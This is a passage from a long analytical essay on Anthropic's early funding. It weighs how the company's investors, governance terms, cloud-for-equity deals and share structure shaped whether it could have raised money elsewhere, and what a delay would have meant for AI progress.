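Google was the first of the four companies known to have invested in Anthropic. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had put in about $300 million for a stake of roughly 10 per cent. Reports dated the deal to late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out and about eighteen months after the founding round. If the Financial Times's figures are right, Google valued the company at about $3 billion, five times as much as Tallinn's group had.

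| Date | Investor | Laboratory | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft | OpenAI | $1 billion |
| March 2021 | Microsoft | OpenAI | Up to $2 billion |
| Late 2022 (reported in February 2023) | Google | Anthropic | About $300 million |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Anthropic | Up to $4 billion, of which $1.25 billion at first |
| October 2023 | Google | Anthropic | Up to $2 billion, of which $500 million at first |

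By then Anthropic had a model these companies could use, which it did not have in early 2021. In July 2023, two months before Amazon announced its investment, Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic was working with Amazon on Bedrock, a service that let Amazon's cloud customers use Claude and other models. Microsoft's success with ChatGPT had also given Google and Amazon a reason to hurry. Their investments are therefore weak evidence of what they would have done in 2021.

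Amazon gained a great deal from its investment in Anthropic. It does not disclose the size of its stake, but Fortune (2026) gives estimates of $135 billion to $160 billion when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. An executive proposing the investment in 2021 could not have pointed to gains like these.

### Cloud-for-equity deals

Google and Amazon could earn money from Anthropic in a way that Tallinn or a venture firm could not. In a cloud-for-equity deal, a cloud provider buys shares in a lab, and the lab spends much of the money renting the provider's computers. The Financial Times reported that Google's investment worked this way. Amazon's deal made it Anthropic's main cloud provider.

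Suppose Google had invested the whole $124 million in 2021 and Anthropic had spent $80 million of it on Google's computers. If supplying them cost Google $48 million, it would have made a profit of $32 million and in effect paid only $92 million for the same fifth of the company. If the lab grew, its payments to Google would grow too. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, likewise expected the main return on the 2019 investment in OpenAI to come from cloud revenue if OpenAI succeeded.

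The saving is real only if the computers would otherwise have sat idle. If Google could have rented them to another customer at the same price, it would have made the $32 million anyway. The laboratory also loses some freedom to look for a cheaper provider.

According to the Reuters list of backers on KSL, Amazon has since invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. That spending commitment is about three times everything Amazon has invested or promised. Amazon made its early investments, $8 billion between 2023 and 2025, as loans that convert into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Such a loan lets both sides put off agreeing on what the company is worth, which would have been useful in 2021, when hardly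 anyone could value Anthropic.

So a cloud company could have justified a higher price than a venture firm for the same shares in early 2021. But it would probably have wanted access to the lab's technology as well as payments for computing. Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, and Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 employees at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders, however, meant to keep the core technical details of their models to themselves.

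### Could a large company have hired them instead?

Hiring the founders would have been much cheaper than funding them. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever about $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing. At that rate, a company could have employed all eleven people for about $21 million a year and let them use computers it already owned. DeepMind had recently hired one of their colleagues, Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI and, according to Hao, brought DeepMind a memo on the benefits of scaling language models.

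The founders would probably have refused to join one of these companies as a group. Amodei had already worked in two corporate laboratories. According to Big Technology, the one at Baidu fell apart after turf battles and interference from powerful people in China, and his ten months at Google Brain were spent in a "large-company morass". At OpenAI he directed a large part of the computing power but could not decide when to release a model, whom to hire or how the company presented itself. These are "not things that you control just by training the models", he said. Jack Clark recalled that the group spent half its time at OpenAI trying to convince other people of its views, and at Google it would have had many more people to convince.

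The founders might have accepted such an offer if they could have stayed in charge. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Anthropic discussed a merger with OpenAI that might have made Amodei the head of both. Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first showed "excitement", according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. This suggests the founders objected less to large organisations than to working for people they did not trust.

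That same weekend, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary for Altman and his staff within hours, and estimated that taking on the whole OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion. Nadella said the worst outcome would have been for them to "go to our competition". A large company could therefore give a team its own organisation when it feared losing its members. But OpenAI's staff had made ChatGPT, and no company had comparable reasons to fear losing Anthropic's founders in early 2021. If the founders had failed to raise money, several companies would more likely have hired them one at a time.

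The effect this would have had on the pace of AI is hard to judge. At Google the founders would have had far more computing power than $124 million could buy, along with software and colleagues that Anthropic had to find for itself. If Hao is right about Google's leaders, the founders might have spent 2021 competing with other teams for that computing power, but they could still have improved PaLM or finished it sooner. Google was slow to turn its research into products, and did not open a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public until March 2023, so the founders' work might have reached the public later. OpenAI would have had one fewer competitor, but Google would have been in a stronger position when ChatGPT's release put it under pressure to move faster.

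## Would other investors have accepted the same terms?

An investor with $124 million to spend would also have had to accept the kind of company the founders wanted to run. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation that had no product and planned to concentrate on research. The founders would stay in charge, and a committee would eventually choose at least one director. Tallinn and Moskovitz probably saw some of these terms as advantages, but a venture firm would have seen most of them as drawbacks and might have offered less, even if it thought as highly of the team.

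TIME reported in 2024 that venture capitalists usually advised companies to innovate on their product but not on their business structure. Anthropic's founders ignored this advice because they expected AI to become powerful enough to need new forms of governance.

### Board seats and votes in 2021

Little is public about who controlled the company at the time of the round. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the board. A lead investor normally takes a board seat, but Tallinn didn't, and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. *Jaan Tallinn*, an undated copy of an encyclopedia article on doc.surf, calls him a board observer, who can attend meetings but not vote.

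Muehlhauser did become a director, though it is unclear when, and stepped down in May 2024. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) had a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy had the right to fill his seat. If that guess is right, the founding investors had more influence over the board than Tallinn's absence from it suggests.

The founding round's shares seem to have carried votes. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines a 2024 version of the company's charter. Under that version, changing certain parts of the company's governance required either 75 per cent of all the votes or separate majorities among the founders' voting shares, the founding round's shares and the other voting preferred shares. The founding investors could therefore block the second route if they acted together. Anthropic probably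 added this rule in 2023, so it is an uncertain guide to the voting rights those investors had in 2021.

Founder control was not unusual in itself. The investors bought roughly a fifth of the company, so with one vote per share, the founders and staff would have outvoted them in any general vote. A venture firm that buys a fifth of a start-up expects this and usually protects itself with a board seat and the right to veto a few major decisions, such as a sale of the company.

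### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would probably have put off very few venture firms. Stockholders in such a company still elect the directors, and only stockholders can sue directors for neglecting their duties. The main difference is that stockholders would find it harder to win a case against directors who had put safety ahead of profit, as Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME. He called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate" and said he knew of no way for the public to enforce it.

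The public purpose was also broad enough to cover almost any useful product. According to Willison (2026), the earliest charter, from 2021, committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

Venture firms already had experience with public benefit corporations. Lemonade, an insurance company backed by Sequoia Capital, was one when it went public in July 2020. Coursera, an online education company with several venture investors, became one in February 2021 and went public the next month. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, studied venture investments in such companies and concluded that the form was gaining acceptance. They thought it might be only "a secondary factor" in the firms' decisions, but they expected the money to go mainly to small, new companies for some years. Anthropic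 was small and new, but it wanted far more money than most such companies.

More recent evidence supports this. Chen and Mezzanotti found in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (2026) that Delaware's public benefit corporations raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. Founders who choose this form may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the finding doesn't show that the form doubled Anthropic's chances. But part of the difference seems to come from the investors. Venture firms put more money into these companies after raising funds with a social aim, and less after American states passed laws against that kind of investing. So some firms liked the form for reasons unrelated to effective altruism.

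### A committee that could choose directors

The founding investors also accepted a much stranger term, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was due to elect its first director in 2023. The 2021 investment documents already provided for the committee, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and Anthropic redesigned it in the intervening time.

The result was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company. Its special class of stock lets it elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

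TIME dates the founders' decision to set up the Trust to 2023, which makes the 2021 terms look more conventional than they were. But it is not public how many directors the original committee could eventually have elected, or whether stockholders could overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped the company design the later version, describes the stockholders' power to amend the Trust as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders' interests. A venture firm in 2021 would very likely have asked for a similar power.

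Another investor might well have accepted the committee with that protection. The committee would do nothing for two years, and by then Anthropic would need more money and its investors could reopen the question. Venture capitalists also had less reason to worry about unusual governance in 2021 than they do now. They had not yet seen a board remove the head of a leading AI laboratory, and might have considered the committee odd but harmless. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers spent the weekend asking Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, partly because even the directors chosen by the Trust have legal duties to stockholders.

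### Research before revenue

Venture firms would have found a delay in revenue harder to accept because it reduces their return. Most venture funds are set up to last about ten years. Suppose a firm wants to earn 25 per cent a year on its investment. If it sells its shares after seven years, it needs 4.8 times its money back (1.25⁷). If two years of pure research push the sale back to the ninth year, it needs 7.5 times (1.25⁹). The delay therefore raises the sale price the firm needs by 56 per cent, before counting dilution from the extra money the company has to raise in the meantime.

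Venture firms often fund drug developers that are many years from selling a drug, but clinical trials give them clear points at which to stop paying. Anthropic had no such points, because its scaling laws could not predict sales.

Index Ventures emphasized products when it explained why it backed Cohere, as did Greylock with Adept, which suggests that products mattered to both firms. Venture firms did fund Safe Superintelligence without any prospect of early sales, but that was in 2024, three years after Anthropic's round.

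Anthropic's plan was less strict than that. Its announced focus on research "in the immediate term" was a forecast rather than a binding promise. Amodei also said the company's goal was to make research advances and then deploy the resulting systems "in a way that benefits people". A hopeful investor could have expected from this two years of research followed by a business, which is roughly what happened. Anthropic released its Claude chatbot in July 2023, according to Big Technology, 26 months after announcing the founding round. Two years later, its annualised revenue was almost $4.5 billion.

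A less hopeful investor would have wanted a deadline, and the founders had a strong reason to refuse one. Israel told TIME that being early to market with the best model brings a clear economic advantage, but that more time for testing makes a company more confident that a model is safe. He said it was "very important" that nobody could pressure Anthropic into a launch it was unsure about. A contract that required a product within a year would have created that pressure. The founders might have agreed to a milder term, such as selling a few businesses access to an early model, since Amodei's memo at OpenAI had left a quarter of the ideal company for the market.

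### What later investors accepted

Sam Bankman-Fried accepted the least control of any early investor known to have put in a large sum. FTX paid $500 million in 2022 for 13.56 per cent of Anthropic, Big Technology reported. That was 86 per cent of the round, yet he got non-voting shares and no board seat. Amodei said he had seen enough "red flags" to insist on these terms. But Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who cared about AI safety, so his acceptance is weak evidence that investors who mainly wanted a profit would have done the same.

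The later buyers of his shares are a better test. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold most of the stake in March 2024 to buyers that included the trading firm Jane Street and a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. TIME reported two months later that the holders of these shares still had no vote. The buyers were mostly looking for a return, and voting rights evidently weren't essential to them. By then, though, Anthropic was one of the best-known AI companies in the world.

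Spark Capital got more in 2023, when it became the first venture firm to lead one of Anthropic's rounds. Anthropic created a board seat for investors in that round and later ones, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark, took it. At the same time, Anthropic gave the Trust its special stock. The investors would hold one of the five board seats, and the Trust would control three by November 2024.

Investors later seem to have won some of this power back. Under the charter of March 2025, certain decisions can require the approval of either the investors' director or at least 61 per cent of the board. Three directors on a board of five are 60 per cent, so the Trust's three directors could not make those decisions alone. A 2023 version of the charter lacked this clause, so investors were evidently still bargaining over control after accepting the Trust.

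Amazon and Google own no voting shares in Anthropic. Each held less than 15 per cent of the company in 2024, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake is now capped at 12 per cent. Going without votes may have mattered little to them, because they also earn money by renting computers to Anthropic, and a large technology company that buys votes in an AI laboratory invites questions from competition regulators. A venture firm has neither reason to give up its vote.

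The company's 2026 registration statement, called an S-1, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
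| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

This arrangement gives the founders much more power than their stakes would. Figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that the seven together own about a tenth of the company. Their single Class F share nevertheless outvotes everyone else on most matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they would generally not be able to affect the outcome of any vote, but they still bought enough in November to set a record.

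### Good terms or a strong bargaining position?

One can take all this as proof that the terms were never an obstacle. Investors with no interest in effective altruism accepted far less control in 2024 and 2026 than Tallinn's group had in 2021. If they accepted having no vote, a venture firm that believed in the founders could surely have accepted a public benefit corporation and a committee that would not act for two years.

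The other possibility is that investors accepted these terms only because the early money had allowed Anthropic to become so valuable. The founders used that money to hire staff and train models without giving a venture firm influence over their plans. By the time they needed conventional investors, they could turn some away.

When companies list their shares, investors may accept fewer votes because the founders have bargaining power, rather than because they don't care about control. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that since 1980, technology companies that listed with unequal voting shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Taking votes away from shareholders probably didn't improve the companies that much. More likely, the founders of the most promising companies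 could demand more control, and investors bought the shares anyway.

Anthropic's bargaining power explains the limits on investors' control well, since these grew stricter as the company became more valuable. Venture firms had accepted the same legal form from much weaker companies before 2021, so bargaining power isn't needed to explain that term. Board seats were probably negotiable. The founders gave Spark one when it led a round, and they would likely have given one to a venture firm that offered $124 million two years earlier.

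Spark, Amazon and Google all invested after Anthropic had built a model it could sell. None of the later investors had to accept the delay in revenue, so their decisions don't show whether others would have accepted it in 2021. The closest comparison from before ChatGPT is Inflection, but its founders had unusually close ties to their backers.

A venture firm with doubts about the wait could have asked for a lower price instead of a deadline. If it had paid 30 per cent less per share than Tallinn's group, the founders would have had to sell about 29 per cent of the company to raise $124 million, rather than 22.5 per cent. They would still have had a comfortable majority of the votes and their two years of research, so they would have been much more likely to accept that offer than one at Tallinn's price with a launch date in the contract.

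## How long would the founders have had to wait without this money?

Anthropic's later rounds are the best guide to when ordinary investors became willing to fund it. The first round led by a venture firm, the $450 million Series C, was announced in May 2023, which suggests a wait of two years. The wait may have been shorter, because investors often commit money months before a company announces it. Court papers and share prices allow a closer estimate.

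### Half a billion dollars in October 2021

When Anthropic announced its $580 million Series B in April 2022, it named six investors, and again none was a venture firm. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research had all joined the founding round. The others were Sam Bankman-Fried and two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the money and paid it long before the announcement. After FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, its new managers asked a court for permission to sell the stake and dated the purchase to October 2021, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. The Block gives the same month. So the founding round had to support Anthropic for only about five months before four times as much money arrived.

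Bankman-Fried also paid 4.4 times as much per share as Tallinn's group. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article about his lost fortune, puts his holding at 44.5 million shares, or about $11.23 each, and Forge lists the same price for the Series B. Tallinn's group had paid $2.57. Anthropic had no product in October 2021 and did not publish its first major papers until December, so Bankman-Fried was investing in much the same team and plan.

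This gives some support to Tallinn's belief that the founders could have got a better valuation elsewhere. But the price Bankman-Fried paid is poor evidence of what a careful venture firm would have paid. He was an effective altruist, and Huxiu reports that prosecutors found he had taken the $500 million from FTX's customers.

### Where the other $400 million came from

Forbes credits $1.1 billion to billionaires, but Anthropic had announced only $704 million before Spark invested. Google almost certainly accounts for the gap. In March 2023, Kate Clark's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* mentioned an earlier investment of $400 million. ChainCatcher's summary of the same news, *The artificial intelligence company Anthropic, which was led by SBF*, names Google as the source of that money and as one of the investors behind the $1.1 billion. Together, the two sums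 make $1.104 billion, so more than a third of the money Forbes credits to billionaires came from a company.

The share records fit this explanation. Forge's total for the Series B is $401.5 million more than Anthropic announced, and Forge also lists Google's venture arm among the buyers. At $11.23 a share, the extra money would have bought almost exactly 10 per cent of the company, while the Financial Times's lower figure of about $300 million would have bought only 7.5 per cent.

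The differing valuations for the Series C are easier to explain. Clark gave $4.1 billion as the company's value before the new money, while SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic raises another $300M, bringing its value to $4.1B* (2023) treated the same figure as the value afterwards. Spark was leading a $300 million investment at that point, and the round later grew to $450 million. Adding $450 million to $4.1 billion gives $4.55 billion, the post-money valuation that Forge records. Forbes's $5 billion may be rounded, or it may reflect what the founders wanted, since ChainCatcher reports that Anthropic told some possible investors it hoped for at least $5 billion.

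| Money committed | Investors | Sum | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tallinn and others | $125 million | $2.57 |
| October 2021 | FTX | $500 million | $11.23 |
| Late 2022 or early 2023 | Google | About $400 million | $11.23 (inferred) |
| March to May 2023 | Spark, Menlo and others | $446 million | $11.23 |

Spark's group therefore paid no more per share in spring 2023, after ChatGPT's release, than Bankman-Fried had paid about a year and a half earlier. That price may understate Anthropic's progress, because technology valuations had fallen sharply in 2022 and investors may have disliked sharing ownership with a bankrupt exchange. Even so, a venture firm would probably have refused to pay $11.23 a share in October 2021.

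### Why Spark and Menlo invested

Yasmin Razavi, the Spark partner who led the Series C, told Forbes that she had to argue for the investment in two long memos to her partners, and that it was the largest in the firm's history. She called it "a big leap of faith, but this was the team that built GPT-3".

The team had the same record in May 2021, so if that was enough for Spark, another venture firm might have accepted the same argument two years earlier. But Razavi needed two memos to persuade her partners at Spark in 2023, when they could try ChatGPT and Anthropic had its own model. Someone making the case in 2021 would have had only the founders' record. Spark's investment was also the largest it had ever made, and at the $75 million Forbes reports, it would have covered only three fifths of the founding round.

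Matt Murphy's firm, Menlo Ventures, joined the same round. In the interview Huxiu published, he said Menlo considered Anthropic at least the second-best company in its field, with an outstanding team. He also said its model did very well in tests and the market was enormous. In 2021 the founders could have offered the team but not the model, and few investors thought of language models as an enormous market. Murphy says Menlo decided to bet heavily on AI at the end of 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out.

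Even then, Menlo chose not to lead the Series C. Murphy said it could have, but was put off by a price of more than $4 billion for a company with no revenue. It bought a smaller stake, mainly so that it could try to lead the next round. By the end of 2023 Anthropic's revenue had reportedly grown from nothing to about $85 million, and Menlo agreed to lead at a valuation of $18 billion. It needed more than $500 million, much of it from its own clients, and Murphy spent 30 to 45 days worrying that Menlo would fail to raise it. Anthropic would not let Menlo share any financial forecasts, and many large state pension funds said they could not responsibly invest without them. So a year after ChatGPT, raising money from ordinary investors was still hard, even for a company with customers.

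### ChatGPT, Claude and hindsight

Two changes between 2021 and 2023 make these rounds hard to interpret. ChatGPT had shown that a great many people wanted to use a language model. Anthropic had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, some months after Bankman-Fried's money arrived, and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Without early money, the founders would have had no Claude to show Spark, so they could not have just waited until March 2023 and raised the same $450 million. They might well have raised a first round, though, as Mistral did that June when it was weeks old.

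Without Anthropic as a competitor, OpenAI might also have released ChatGPT later, and Anthropic's founders would then have waited longer for investors to change their minds.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes the early caution look foolish. The listing broke the fundraising record SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). At least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more (The Information, *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go*).

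But nobody could have known this in 2021. Murphy recalled that even in 2023, it sounded crazy to suggest that Anthropic might one day be worth $40 billion or $45 billion. An investor who gave the company a 1 per cent chance of reaching $100 billion was not necessarily wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Huxiu reports that at Bankman-Fried's fraud trial, his lawyers wanted to cite the investment as evidence of his business judgement, and prosecutors asked the judge to keep Anthropic's valuation out of the case. The listing proves that the shares were an excellent purchase, but it isn't evidence of who else would have bought them.

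### "On a clock"

The founders did not think they could wait. One of the people who left with Amodei told Karen Hao, for her history of OpenAI, that the scaling laws meant the cost of training leading models would keep rising, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock".

Anthropic's plans two years later suggest that this was right. In April 2023 TechCrunch described a Series C pitch deck in which the company proposed a model that would take about 10²⁵ calculations to train, some 32 times as many as the roughly 3.1 × 10²³ used for GPT-3. Anthropic expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months. The founding round would have covered an eighth of that, but in 2021 it was enough to consider training a model on the scale of GPT-3.

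Anthropic was asking for money, so it had a reason to present a large budget as necessary. A company that started later could also have bought better chips and copied published methods. But competing with the leaders would have taken far more money in 2023 than in 2021.

Without the founding round, the founders could have started smaller, found other rich backers, waited, or given up on an independent laboratory.

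### A smaller start

Venture firms were investing about $25 million to $40 million in comparable teams in late 2020 and 2021, and they put $65 million into Adept in April 2022. If Anthropic had employed an average of 20 people for its first 18 months, at $500,000 each per year, staff would have cost $15 million. That would have left $109 million of the founding round for computing, compared with $50 million from a round like Adept's, $25 million from one like Cohere's and $10 million from one like AI21's.

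With $25 million for computing, the founders might have trained one model the size of GPT-3 if nothing went wrong, but with $10 million they almost certainly could not have. They could still have done some of the research that Anthropic listed when it announced the Series B, such as reverse-engineering small language models. But much of the company's purpose was to study safety problems that appear only in large models.

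In the narrow counterfactual, where only the founding round's EA-linked investors are absent, starting small would have been a minor setback for the founders. They would have needed enough money to last until Bankman-Fried invested in October 2021. At $500,000 a year each, eleven people would have cost about $4 million over nine months, which Schmidt alone could have paid. The main risk is that Bankman-Fried might have been less eager to fund a company that other effective altruists had not funded.

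In the wide counterfactual, without any EA-linked money, Anthropic would still have existed in 2021, but with less money and on different terms. Its $25 million or $40 million would have had to last until Google invested in late 2022 or Spark in 2023. Cohere got from its $40 million round to its $125 million round by selling access to its models. Anthropic would probably have had to do the same, which would have made it much more of a product company than its founders wanted.

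### Other rich backers

Bankman-Fried is also the obvious replacement for Tallinn in the narrow counterfactual. According to Huxiu, he had a fortune of more than $10 billion before he turned 30, so he could have afforded the whole founding round. At the price he paid in October, the founders would have raised $124 million by selling about 5 per cent of the company instead of a fifth. He would probably have offered less in May, before the company had done any work, but he could have gone well below his October price and still matched Tallinn's.

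With Bankman-Fried's money, Anthropic could have bought the same computers and hired the same staff. But the founders would have depended more on him, and his business collapsed 13 months after he invested. By then they would have spent much of his money, as they had in reality, but they would have had fewer friendly shareholders to ask for more. In the narrow counterfactual, the founders could probably still have raised the money elsewhere, though it would still have come from effective altruism.

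The wide counterfactual leaves fewer possible investors. Schmidt invested, and McClave may not have had ties to effective altruism. If Schmidt invested $42 million, the upper estimate of his share, the founders would have had about as much as Cohere raised in 2021. To reach $124 million, they would have needed two more investments of that size.

Bill Gates and Reid Hoffman both backed Inflection within a year, which shows that some rich technologists were willing to fund a new AI lab. But Hoffman sat on OpenAI's board in 2021, and Gates had close ties to Microsoft, which had just agreed to invest more in OpenAI. Both might have hesitated to fund people who had left OpenAI. Other rich technologists could have supplied part of the money in 2021, but it is hard to name anyone who would have led the round.

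### A delay of one to two years

If Bankman-Fried had still acted as he did, the wait in the narrow counterfactual would have been five months at most, which would have had little effect on what Anthropic could build. A longer wait would have been much riskier. If he had asked to see a year's work first, the founders would have come back to him only weeks before FTX went bankrupt.

In the wide counterfactual, the founders might have raised about half the money after a year, judging by Adept's round in April 2022. Inflection's backers invested more than $124 million around then, though perhaps little of it came from venture firms. The clearest date for a venture firm leading a round of this size in Anthropic is March 2023, when Clark reported Spark's investment, just over 21 months after the founding round. So the founders would probably have waited one to two years for $124 million of conventional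 money, and more likely closer to two if they insisted on doing research first.

A group of eleven could not have worked unpaid for that long, and other laboratories would have been glad to hire them. Some would have taken jobs and might have been reluctant to quit again. If half the group had dropped out, Razavi's argument about the team that built GPT-3 would also have been weaker.

The remaining founders would also have fallen behind in training models. Anthropic trained its first Claude about a year after the founding round. On the same schedule, a company that raised its first money in March 2023 would have trained a comparable model in spring 2024, a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. It could have raised more money by then and perhaps caught up faster, but it would have started as one of many new labs instead of OpenAI's main start-up challenger.

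### No independent laboratory

The founders seem unlikely to have given up altogether in the narrow counterfactual, because a small sum could have kept the group together until October 2021. Giving up is a real possibility in the wide counterfactual, where they might have failed to agree terms with a venture firm or preferred a job at Google to two years of asking for money. Such jobs might have given them more computing power, but the team of around 40 that Anthropic had by April 2022 would have been scattered across several employers.

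Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies who has supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, thinks Anthropic's founders made AI more dangerous by speeding it up. In his view, Amodei's circle published the scaling laws for competitors to read and pushed OpenAI to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 when other companies were holding back. He thinks they removed most of the bottlenecks, first with those models and then by racing to compete at Anthropic. He guesses OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years.

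Much of this happened before 2021, without money from Tallinn's group. The founders had already built GPT-3 and published the scaling laws, so failing to raise money would not have changed either. For the years after 2021, Ellen points to products such as a version of Claude released in July 2023 that could read about 75,000 words at once, and an early program for operating a web browser, released in October 2024. He admits that none of these was a major advance on what others had. Murphy said in 2026 that Anthropic had since reached first place in its industry, which makes Ellen's case stronger than when he made it.

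The usual reply is that the same people would have done similar work elsewhere. Ellen does not accept this kind of argument and points to Google's hesitation before ChatGPT, which suggests that the founders might have achieved less at Google than on their own. But they could also have returned to OpenAI, which needed no persuading and had Microsoft's computers, so the reply is fairly convincing for the founders themselves.

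This argument is less convincing for the people the founders recruited. Ellen argues that laboratories like Anthropic use their concern about safety to attract engineers who share it, and some of those engineers would probably have refused to work for OpenAI. Google and Amazon also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic from 2023 onwards. Google could have spent that money on its own researchers, but Amazon had no comparable laboratory and might have spent much less on models of this kind if Anthropic hadn't existed.
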